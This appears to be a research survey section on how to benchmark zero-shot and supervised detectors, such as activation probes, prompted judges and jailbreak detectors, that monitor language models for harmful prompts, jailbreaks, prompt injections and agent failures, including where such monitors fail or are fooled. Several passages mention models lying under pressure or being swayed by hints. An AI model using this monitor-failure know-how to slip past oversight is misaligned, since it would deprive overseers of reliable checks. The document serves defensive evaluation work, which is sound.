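When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to use this ability. But the zero-shot test used Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, the kind of data in which word counts can nearly separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, so it provides little information about how the models would do on harder cases.

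### Harmless items that resemble harmful ones

XSTest makes word counts less useful by putting alarming words in both classes. One of its safe prompts is "How can I kill a Python process?", and a matching unsafe prompt asks how to kill a person. The probes in Wang and colleagues' study flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, each time holding out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts for testing. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. Activations can therefore contain information about harm beyond word choice, and a probe can learn it if word choice is a poor guide to harm in the training data.

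The advantage was less consistent on prompts from other sources, ranging from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. A benchmark therefore needs harmless look-alikes from more than one source to show that a probe has stopped relying on the appearance of harm.

Zero-shot judges need the same kind of test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to find instructions that attackers had hidden in emails and other text. When prompted to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of the attacks, but it also flagged 18.9% of prompts from three ordinary harmless datasets and 91.1% of the harmless emails from one of the attack datasets. The judge was mostly reacting to the kind of text, and testing it on the ordinary prompts alone would not have revealed this.

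### Images and requests that matter only together

Some requests are dangerous only with a particular image. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but unsafe if the food is spoiled. Even with the spoiled food, asking for a description of it is harmless. A benchmark for such cases should require a predictor to use both the image and the request.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five public benchmarks in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* and found that images alone could predict the labels in each. They first fitted a simple classifier to the images' basic colour statistics.

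| Benchmark | AUROC from colour statistics alone |
|---|---|
| MMSafeAware | 1.000 |
| VLGuard | 0.989 |
| MOSSBench (one of its parts) | 0.895 |
| VSCBench | 0.593 |
| MSSBench | 0.586 |

VSCBench and MSSBench look much better on this test, but they also have a shortcut. Probes given only two models' internal representations of the image, without the request, ranked unfamiliar images from these benchmarks with AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.899.

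If every image is paired with one harmful and one harmless request, a probe cannot tell from the image alone which request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues did this with 198 images, but a probe could still identify the harmful requests from their wording. On one model, a probe given the request and a blank grey picture scored 0.965, compared with 0.939 for a probe given the request and the photograph.

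Their solution was to combine two scenes with two kinds of request, so that only one of the four combinations is unsafe:

| | Request for a description | Request for help with an action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | Safe | Safe |
| Hazardous scene | Safe | Unsafe |

A predictor that ignores the image has to give both action requests the same score, so it ranks the unsafe case first at most half the time. The same limit applies to a predictor that ignores the request. Either predictor can still reach an ordinary AUROC of (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83, because the unsafe case can outrank two of the three safe ones and tie with the third. That score looks respectable for a predictor that ignores half the input, so the researchers also counted how often the unsafe case came first in its group of four.

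Probes that used both the image and the request ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups on one model and 93.0% on the other. When the models processed the image and the request separately and the probe received both results side by side, the figures were 93.0% and 85.9%. The necessary information is therefore available, but most of it is available without the model combining the two inputs itself.

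### Whole datasets held out

Luo and colleagues cite an estimate that single-source splits overstate AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The estimate comes from Fomin, who compared two ways of testing linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The problem with single-source splits is that the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The name is slightly misleading, since Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total.

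Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random. Fomin's alternative, *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Target model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, whole datasets left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
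| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, so one of the figures in that row seems to contain a small error.)

With random splits, a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so identifying any of these datasets also reveals the label. This is easy, since a classifier trained to name the source of each prompt was right 96.6% of the time on one set of features from Llama.

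Part of the gap may arise because the lower AUROC pools scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. Differing scales can lower the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. But accuracy also fell on all six datasets with an official test set, by 1.2 to 25.4 points, and four of those datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

A benchmark should report results both with only the tested dataset left out of training and with its whole category left out, because another dataset may contain the same kind of harm. The first test shows how a predictor handles a new source, and the second shows how it handles a new kind of harm or attack. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests. The probes caught about 71% of these requests when only the dataset being tested was missing from training, and about 45% when both were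 missing. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, leaving out the whole category made a difference of one point or less.

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making the probes depend less on the dataset, and the best raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which also holds out whole datasets for testing, reports more success from asking the model to classify the input. This makes the model's activations easier to separate across datasets, even if the category labels are meaningless.

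Test cases can also overlap with training cases in less obvious ways. In MSSBench, several requests share the same photograph. When Zhang and colleagues split the data by request, 58.5% of the cases used a photograph that also appeared in another part of the split. One probe detected 88.0% of unsafe cases with this split and 29.9% when the test photographs were all new. Li and colleagues found that item numbers in their own earlier data correlated with the labels, and that some requests appeared in both the training and test sets.

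A cleaner test can still produce high scores. Li and colleagues corrected the numbering, kept repeated requests together and trained new probes on outcome labels. On Llama, the new probes predicted unsafe answers from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.983, or 0.973 among harmful requests alone.

Random splits mainly benefit supervised classifiers, which can learn the quirks of each dataset. A one-class detector can learn only the quirks of its safe data, and a prompted judge is not trained on the dataset at all. A benchmark with random splits can therefore make prompted judges look worse, relative to supervised classifiers, than they would on new data.

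### Baselines that ignore meaning

Removing every shortcut from a benchmark is hard, so researchers should also measure how well the obvious ones predict the labels on their own. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, which varied the persona in the conversation, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama and between 0.64 and 0.71 on the other model families. The probes beat answer length on only one of the four families, despite looking strong in this test.

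Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on their experiment with encoded prompts. When only the harmful prompts were encoded, a measure of how evenly a prompt uses different characters separated them from the harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.997. This measure requires no language model and did better than their detector.

SILENT-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, makes such baselines central to the test. Naagarajan and Streif (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 2026) built it from simulated conversations in which an agent helps airline or retail customers. The agent fails if the company's database is in the wrong state at the end. In most failures, the agent stops or hands the customer to a human without making the requested change. These are failures of reliability, so the results may not carry over to harmful behaviour.

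The main test has 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, of which only 64 succeeded. The zero-shot detector is fitted on successful runs alone. For each step *t*, it takes the agent's *d* activations h_t just before the agent acts, and compares them with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from successful runs:

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

The run's score is its largest z_t. When scoring a successful run, the researchers left that run out of μ and σ.

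| Predictor | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Distance of the activations from successful runs | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The detector's AUROC of 0.787 is 0.287 higher than guessing and 0.071 higher than counting steps. The gain over counting steps is only 0.014 in the airline tasks but 0.209 in retail. The planned significance test compared the detector with transcript length, the weaker of the two simple baselines.

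The detector's score may partly reflect the number of steps, because the largest of many distances tends to be higher than the largest of a few. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the detector's AUROC was 0.679, still better than chance, so the activations contain other information about failure.

The judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures, so the researchers used the probability it assigned to that verdict, but this did not rank failures above successes either. Success depends on the database, which the judge could not inspect, and a polite handover to a human is sometimes the correct outcome. The result comes from one model and one prompt. Naagarajan and Streif cite another study of similar tasks in which no pairing of five judges with five prompting strategies scored above 0.65.

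Simulated customers add another source of error. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o as the customer, the text-based detector scored 0.805 and the activation-based detector scored 0.781. With an open model as the customer, the text-based detector scored 0.547 and the activation-based detector scored 0.810. The higher-scoring detector changed with the simulator, so a benchmark with only one simulator could mislead readers about which detector is better.

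SILENT-Bench also tests whether a method can name the step at which a run went wrong. In one set of runs, always naming the last step was right for 88% of airline failures and 96% of retail failures, compared with 53% and 12% for the activation-based method. Naming the last step scores well because of how failures are labelled. If the agent gives up, no single action ruined the task, so the label marks the point where it gave up, which is usually the end. Only 11% of the 596 failures in the main set had a step after which the task could no longer succeed.

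### SILENT-Bench's supervised comparison

Naagarajan and Streif also compared their detector with a supervised probe, using 165 runs with 144 failures and 21 successes. The probe had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.842 for the zero-shot distance. They attribute the probe's lower score to having too few successes to fit a reliable boundary across 4,096 activations.

However, the researchers tested the probe only on runs absent from its training data, while they scored the distance on the same 21 successful runs they had used to calculate its mean and standard deviation. This makes those runs look more typical than new successful runs would. When they left each successful run out of the calculation before scoring it, the distance had an AUROC of 0.781, slightly below the probe's 0.793.

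With so few successes, a difference of 0.012 is too small to favour either method. The comparison suggests that a zero-shot detector can roughly match a probe when labelled data are this scarce. It doesn't show how the detector would compare with a probe trained on hundreds of successes and failures.

### Realistic rarity

Benchmarks often contain about as many unsafe cases as safe ones, but unsafe cases may be very rare in real use. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector catches 80% of unsafe cases and flags 1% of safe ones. Among 100,000 cases, it catches 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 80 of its 1,079 alarms, about 7%, are correct.

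In general, if a share π of cases is unsafe, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 80% of unsafe cases.

| Share of cases that are unsafe | Precision with 1% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% | 89.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44.5% |
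| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.4% |

A real detector would usually catch fewer unsafe cases at the stricter threshold, so the last column is optimistic. Naagarajan and Streif made the same calculation for a version of their detector that combines several signals and caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. Its precision in the test was 98% because 87% of the runs were failures. Precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

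A benchmark needs enough safe cases to measure a very low false-alarm rate. It doesn't need 999 safe cases for every unsafe one, because the formula can convert its detection and false-alarm rates to any level of rarity. The formula that Gao used to set alarm thresholds requires at least 2,995 independent safe cases for a 0.1% limit on false alarms, far more than the 250 in XSTest.

A benchmark also needs two separate sets of safe cases. One should contain harmless prompts that look unsafe, like those in XSTest and OR-Bench, to test whether a detector relies on shortcuts. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so a detector's false-alarm rate on them will probably be much higher than in normal traffic. The other set should therefore contain ordinary traffic, to estimate how many false alarms an operator would have to handle.

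## When is a comparison with a supervised classifier fair?

Comparing a zero-shot predictor with a supervised classifier should show how much labels add, but it can only do that if the labels are the main difference between the two.

### What has to match

The comparison is fair only if both methods predict the same thing. If the aim is to predict which attacks succeed, a zero-shot method that beats a classifier trained only to recognise harmful requests may still do worse than one trained on attack outcomes.

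The zero-shot method and the supervised classifier also need the same inputs and the same access to the model's internals. Chan and colleagues' comparison of a trained probe with a prompted model did not meet this condition, because only the probe had access to activations. Both methods should use the same underlying model too, because a stronger model can make up for missing labels.

For a fair comparison, the test data must be equally familiar or unfamiliar to both methods, and both thresholds must be set by the same rule. If one method's threshold is chosen to give the best F1 on labelled unsafe cases and the other's is fixed at 0.5, the difference in their scores may come from the thresholds. A simple fair rule is to set each threshold so that both methods flag the same share of the same held-out safe cases. Each method's *label budget* should include the labels used to choose its settings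 as well as those used to fit it.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) come close to a matched comparison in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked four open models (12 to 32 billion parameters) questions with two possible answers and tried to influence the answer, for instance with a hint from the user. When a model gave the suggested answer, a monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the influence. After the exchange, the same model acted as the monitor by answering a yes-or-no question about its behaviour. The trained version of the monitor used a small set of extra weights, which were fitted on labelled examples and switched on only after the exchange had ended.

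| Monitor (AUROC) | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot question | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Margin between the two answers' logits | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Trained, same text in a different chat format | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained, original exchange | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Training raised the AUROC by 0.17 to 0.32, while access to the original computations mattered much less. The researchers trained monitors on altered versions of the exchange, which made the model compute something different. The best of these monitors came within 0.014 of those trained on the original, although those trained on a paraphrase scored only 0.87 to 0.91.

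The margin, shown in the second row, closed most of the gap, even though it is a single number that can rank cases without any training once its sign is known. Presumably a model that only just preferred the suggested answer was more likely to have been swayed. A better way of reading the model could therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of labels, and a comparison that included only the zero-shot question would not have shown this.

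### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

A supervised classifier's score on the same test can vary widely with its training data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Probes trained on 590 examples written by language models, which were given only the concept's definition and one worked example, had an average AUROC of 0.71. The same kind of probe scored 0.98 when trained on data from the test distribution.

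A zero-shot predictor with an AUROC of 0.85 would beat one of these probes and lose to the other. Comparing it with the first probe shows whether to trust an existing classifier on data unlike its training data, while comparing it with the second shows what a team could gain by labelling its own traffic. Researchers should report both comparisons, because a win over a classifier on unfamiliar data, like GradSafe's over Llama Guard, doesn't show what the team could gain by labelling.

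Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, report results on both familiar and unfamiliar data for probes on a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes to detect harassment and violence in English passages, then tested them on English and other languages. In a second test, the familiar and unfamiliar data differed in format, with chat conversations on one side and other text on the other. The probes sometimes scored higher on the unfamiliar data because the two test sets were not equally difficult. Scoring the zero-shot method on both sets would help separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity, since the method was not trained on either.

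### Where labels enter a zero-shot method

To find hidden labels, one can go through the decisions behind a method and ask which data settled each one.

| Decision | How labels can enter | An alternative without unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference examples | Unsafe prompts define a direction or an average | A written description, or safe examples only |
| Layer or type of feature | The researcher keeps the one with the best AUROC | Combine all layers, or fix the choice in advance |
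| Sign | The researcher keeps the direction with the higher AUROC | Infer it from the meaning of a contrast pair |
| Prompt wording | The researcher keeps the wording that scores best | Average several wordings |
| Threshold | The researcher maximises accuracy or F1 | Use a percentile of scores on safe cases |

Researchers sometimes use labels to make these choices even for methods they call unsupervised. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of finding a direction for truth in a model's activations. For the "completely unsupervised" ones, including contrast-consistent search, they chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC. They also used the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on a set of maths problems, and they needed the answers to identify that layer. Tillman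 and Mossing likewise used the training labels to choose the sign for a method they call unsupervised.

One reliable label may be enough to choose a signal's sign if the signal is strong. The choice matters a great deal if the signal is weak or reversed, as it was when Luo and colleagues used an attention score to predict successful attacks.

Trying many options on the test set also makes useless predictors look informative. With 50 unsafe and 50 safe test cases, the AUROC of a random predictor has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Keeping whichever sign scores better raises its expected AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.55. The best of 20 independent random predictors would score about 0.61 on average. The effect would usually be smaller for different wordings of a prompt, because they are not independent. A separate test set avoids the problem altogether.

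Researchers can make some of these choices with unlabelled data instead. *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (Liao, Zheng and Yang, 2022) combines the predictions from a group of prompts into provisional labels, then uses those labels to choose a prompt. This requires no human labels, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts share.

Supervised methods can also use more labels than the size of their training set suggests. Checkervarty trained some probes on as few as 10 examples, but decided when to stop training by checking their performance on a separate labelled set of 290 to 1,908 examples, depending on the concept. A probe trained on 10 examples therefore used at least 300 labels.

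The budget should also list human and synthetic labels separately, since a language model can write hundreds of labelled examples cheaply. It should separate safe examples from unsafe ones too. For instance, Chen and colleagues calibrated their one-class detector with "1%" of the unsafe cases, which was about 3,140 examples.

### Alert and the jailbreaks it was not trained on

Lin and colleagues call the detector in *Alert*, published in January 2026, zero-shot because its training data contain no jailbreaks. The data do contain labelled benign and harmful prompts, so the detector is a supervised classifier of harmful requests, tested on disguised versions of them.

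Alert uses activations from the target model's fourth layer. Lin and colleagues chose this layer by comparing the activations of benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts across the layers of Llama 3. They used prompts from XSTest and jailbreaks from the AutoDAN attack, and found the largest differences in the third and fourth layers.

They then chose which numbers to use within the layer. Part of each layer computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry. The researchers call these lists context features and gating features, and compared them with the hidden states that most probes use. For entry *i* and a type of prompt *p*, they calculated

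RD(i, p) = |mean for prompts of type *p* − mean for harmful prompts| / standard deviation for harmful prompts

An ideal entry is high for benign prompts and low for jailbreaks, so that jailbreaks look like ordinary harmful prompts. Both lists had many such entries, but the hidden states did not. Lin and colleagues needed jailbreaks to check this, and they do not name the attack they used. They also compared jailbreak templates with the requests inside them before deciding to give less weight to tokens far from those in ordinary prompts.

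The tests covered three models, three sets of harmful prompts and three attacks. AutoDAN, XSTest and Llama 3 each appear more than once. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the three prompt sets. About half the prompts in each test were benign, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Target model | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon | Alert's overall average | Best other method |
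|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 95.9 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Vicuna | 84.7 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 79.5 |
| Mistral | 90.7 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 55.6 |

Alert shows little sign of overfitting to one attack or model. It never did better on AutoDAN than on the other attacks with the same model and prompts. If the overlap had inflated the scores, we would expect its best results to be on AutoDAN. Its weakest result, 68.4%, was on AutoDAN jailbreaks of XSTest prompts with Vicuna. Lin and colleagues developed the design on Llama 3, but it also worked on Vicuna and Mistral.

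Even so, jailbreaks contributed a lot to the result. With AdvBench prompts and Llama 3, a version of Alert that used the fourth layer's hidden states was 49.0% accurate on AutoDAN, no better than guessing. Switching to the context and gating features raised accuracy to 93.8% without changing the training prompts. A developer who had never seen a jailbreak would have had no evidence that the switch was worthwhile. The choice mattered less for CodeChameleon, where hidden states already scored 93.8%.

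Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each harmful prompt as a harmless one with a similar structure, so Alert could not succeed just by recognising the form of a request. However, they applied the jailbreaks only to harmful prompts, so the tests do not measure how often Alert would flag a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper. Some of Alert's success may come from detecting the wrapper.

They also tried to treat the other methods fairly by resetting the thresholds of three competitors using only benign and plain harmful prompts, because, they point out, people usually set the thresholds of methods such as GradSafe using jailbreaks. But accuracy at one threshold can make an informative score look worthless. On Mistral, a method called Gradient Cuff was right only 25.6% of the time, so reversing its predictions would have given 74.4% accuracy. They would have needed labelled jailbreaks to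 know to reverse the predictions, but reporting AUROC would have shown that the score contained information.

These tests don't include a version of Alert also trained on jailbreaks, which would show how much accuracy the detector loses without that training. The results support the claim that Alert beats five other methods when no method is trained on jailbreaks, but not the claim that it equals a fully supervised detector.

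### How many labels does a probe need?

The strength of a supervised rival depends on how many labels it receives. Wu and Wei's study, published in October 2026, provides a formula for a probe's error, *E* = 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error reaches a floor that depends on the number of parameters *N*, in billions:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

With *D* labels, the error is the floor plus whatever part of the distance from guessing remains:

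E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The constants *A*, α and *B* have to be fitted for each task and model family. For telling true statements from false ones with Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.147, α is 0.216 and *B* is about 3,430. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the formula then gives a floor of 0.095 and predicts an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. These figures are for the larger of the two probe designs, which uses every layer. The simpler design needs one more constant because its error falls more gradually.

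Wu and Wei tested the formula by fitting it to the smaller models of a family and predicting the error for the next larger one. With the maximum number of labels, 72% of the formula's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. Across whole learning curves, from 32 labels upwards, only 47% of the formula's predictions were that close.

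Models of similar size often have similar errors, so the researchers also compared the formula with a baseline that assumes the same error as the largest model already tested. The formula's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline. The formula is useful for planning, but a comparison still requires measuring the learning curve.

The label counts also depend on how the data were made. Wu and Wei built minimal pairs, in which the two examples share every word except the ones that decide the label. Publicly available safety datasets are easier to classify. On half of the 14 that Wu and Wei examined, a probe on a seven-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels. Counting words alone gave an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. A zero-shot predictor that matches a probe on such data may save only a few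 dozen labels.

The study's jailbreak labels record whether the hidden request is harmful, and every example ends with the same refusal, so the results do not show how many labels a probe needs to predict whether a model will comply.

The variety of the training data matters as well as the quantity. Checkervarty compared three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows instructions. For the first two, probes needed a median of 22 synthetic examples to make half of their total improvement, and for the third they needed 164. But when the training examples were all of the same kind as the test cases, probes needed only about 7 to 11 for every concept.

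How well a probe trained on one kind of example works on other kinds depends on what it is trained to detect. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation had an AUROC of 0.98 on other kinds, while a probe trained on one kind of instruction had an AUROC of 0.80 on other kinds. A supervised classifier trained on a thousand similar examples may therefore be weaker than one trained on a hundred varied ones.

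### Probes with a handful of unsafe examples

For rare failures, the realistic comparison is with a classifier trained on very few unsafe examples but plenty of safe ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes with such data. One task was to detect spam, using 1,750 legitimate emails and different numbers of spam emails. The other was to detect dishonest answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model under pressure to lie, using 340 honest answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim held out no data for choosing the probes' settings, because a developer with three examples could not spare any.

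The baseline is balanced training, which uses equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The table shows the change from adding the extra safe examples, averaged over the five best probes. Changes in detection rate are in percentage points, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Test | 1–10 unsafe examples: AUROC | Detection | 50–150 unsafe examples: AUROC | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
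| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages (unfamiliar) | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

The extra safe examples helped most when unsafe ones were scarce, but they lowered the detection rate for text messages, which the training data did not include. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning what ordinary emails look like.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes seemed to learn the generator's style.

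Three limitations weaken the evidence for the title's claim. The researchers point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. The averages cover only the five best-scoring probes, and a developer with three unsafe examples would not know which probes those were. The researchers also used only one layer of each model.

The spam results cannot be used to compare probes with a prompted judge. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when prompted with worked examples, to ensure that it understood each case. The prompted model would therefore have a perfect AUROC on the remaining emails.

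The study suggests a better supervised baseline for one-class detectors. If a detector learns from thousands of safe examples, a supervised probe should receive the same examples plus one, three or ten unsafe ones. The comparison would show how much each additional unsafe example improves detection.

### Expressing a zero-shot score in labels

A learning curve turns these comparisons into a number that is easy to interpret. The steps are:

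1. Train the supervised classifier with increasing numbers of labels, repeating each size with different random samples.
2. Plot its average score against the number of labels, on a logarithmic scale.
3. Draw a horizontal line at the zero-shot predictor's score on the same test set.
4. Read off the number of labels where the curve crosses the line.

If the classifier's curve crosses the zero-shot line at 300 labels, the zero-shot predictor performs as well as a classifier trained on 300 labels. A team that can collect more should probably train a classifier. If the curve starts above the line, the classifier outperforms the zero-shot method even with the smallest number of labels tested. If the curve never reaches the line, the zero-shot method performs better at every number of labels tested.

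The table applies this to Wu and Wei's measured curves for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with their larger probe. They did not test zero-shot predictors, so the scores at the top are hypothetical. A dash means the probe did not reach that score with a million labels.

| Task | AUROC of 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96 | 330 | 920 | 19,000 |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 1,400 | 3,000 | – |
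| Prompt injection | 250 | 1,600 | 8,200 | – |
| Policy violations | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 | – |
| True and false statements | 6,200 | 16,000 | – | – |
| Jailbreaks | 5,000 | 61,000 | – | – |

A supervised classifier would need 330 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.85 on plain harmful requests and 61,000 to reach it on jailbreaks. The number also depends on the model: for harmful requests, the classifier would need 3,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and only 36 on the largest.

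Rearranging Wu and Wei's formula gives an estimate for a model whose curve nobody has measured. If the zero-shot error is E₀, the number of labels is

D = (B / √N) · (0.5 − E₀) / (E₀ − E(N))

as long as E₀ is above the floor. For true and false statements on the seven-billion-parameter model, a zero-shot AUROC of 0.85 comes out at about 7,900 labels, while the measured curve gives 16,000. The formula's AUROC was only about 0.04 too high at that point, but on a flat curve a small error in the score becomes a large error in the number of labels.

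Uncertainty in the zero-shot score has the same effect. For policy violations, a supervised classifier needs 11,000 labels to match a zero-shot score of 0.85 and 220,000 to match 0.90. Researchers should therefore read the curve at both ends of the zero-shot score's confidence interval and report the range of label counts. They also need enough of the curve to see where it reaches the zero-shot score. Naagarajan and Streif's probe, with 21 successful runs, gives only one point near the start.

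*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) used horizontal distance to compare fine-tuning a language model with and without a prompt. Both methods improve with more data, so each has its own curve, and the distance between the curves varies. The study averages this distance over the range of scores that both methods reach, by dividing the area between the curves by the height of that range. On average, the prompt was worth hundreds of examples. The same calculation would suit zero-shot methods that people later improve with labels, such as GradSafe and its supervised version.

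Tillman and Mossing drew GPT-4o's zero-shot performance as a horizontal line. They asked the model about a passage and used the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits as the zero-shot score. This score was a strong baseline for detecting harassment and violence, but probes overtook it with enough training data. For detecting the model's own factual errors, every type of probe was substantially better.

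The probes in these graphs used more labels than the horizontal axis shows. The axis counts only positive examples, but the training sets contained as many negative ones, so 50 on the axis means 100 labels. The researchers also used labelled data to choose the layer and other settings.

The zero-shot score may be too low. Tillman and Mossing say that they put little effort into the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. On the supervised side, a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. A better prompt would increase the number of labelled examples a classifier needs to match the zero-shot method, and a better classifier would reduce it, so the result applies only to the pair of methods tested.

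## How can two methods look equal when they are not?

Two methods can look equal even in a well-matched comparison if the researchers report the wrong measure, test too few cases, or use the labels to decide whether a high score means safe or unsafe.

### High AUROC, low detection rate

AUROC is the average detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. An operator who can accept false alarms on at most 1% of safe cases uses only the first hundredth of that range. A detector that caught no unsafe cases there and all of them beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99. If the detection rates of two detectors differed by 50 percentage points in that first hundredth and were identical elsewhere, their AUROCs would differ by only 0.005.

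Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found gaps of this kind in 12 open models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The study's two main supervised methods learn a direction in the activations from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The simpler one takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. The other, Soft-AUC, starts from that direction *w* and adjusts it to maximise the average of

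σ(w · (x_i − x_j))

over all pairs of a harmful prompt *i* and a harmless prompt *j*. Here *x* stands for a prompt's activations, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The average is a smoothed version of AUROC, because it is highest when harmful prompts outscore harmless ones.

Other methods use no harmful examples to find their direction. One takes the direction along which harmless prompts vary most. Another, related to LatentBiopsy, measures the angle between a prompt's activations and the average for harmless prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the prompt's text is under the model, and a random direction serves as a control. The test had 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, including 250 from XSTest. The table shows averages over the 12 models.

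| Method | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC (supervised) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Mean difference (supervised) | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Main direction of harmless variation | 0.665 | 1.1% |
| Random direction | 0.641 | 3.2% |
| Angle from harmless average | 0.607 | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.587 | 0.2% |

The two supervised methods differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by 9 percentage points in detection rate. On six of the models, Soft-AUC's detection rate was 14 to 19 points higher, and on the other six the difference was at most 2.5 points. The threshold depends on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts, so a few harmless prompts with very high scores can greatly lower the detection rate while hardly changing the AUROC.

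No zero-shot score had an AUROC above 0.78 on any model. Their detection rates were below 5% on every model according to the paper's text, but its tables list 7.0% and 7.8% for the random direction on two of the models. Guessing would catch 1% at this threshold, and the angle and perplexity scores caught less than that.

A similar gap can appear when a developer updates a model and keeps the old probe. Llorente-Saguer took the mean-difference direction from a Gemma model without instruction training and applied it to the instruction-trained version. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the instruction-trained model's own direction, but its detection rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1%. The one-class detector on LLaMA3-8B also had an AUROC close to the supervised probe's, but it caught half as many unsafe cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

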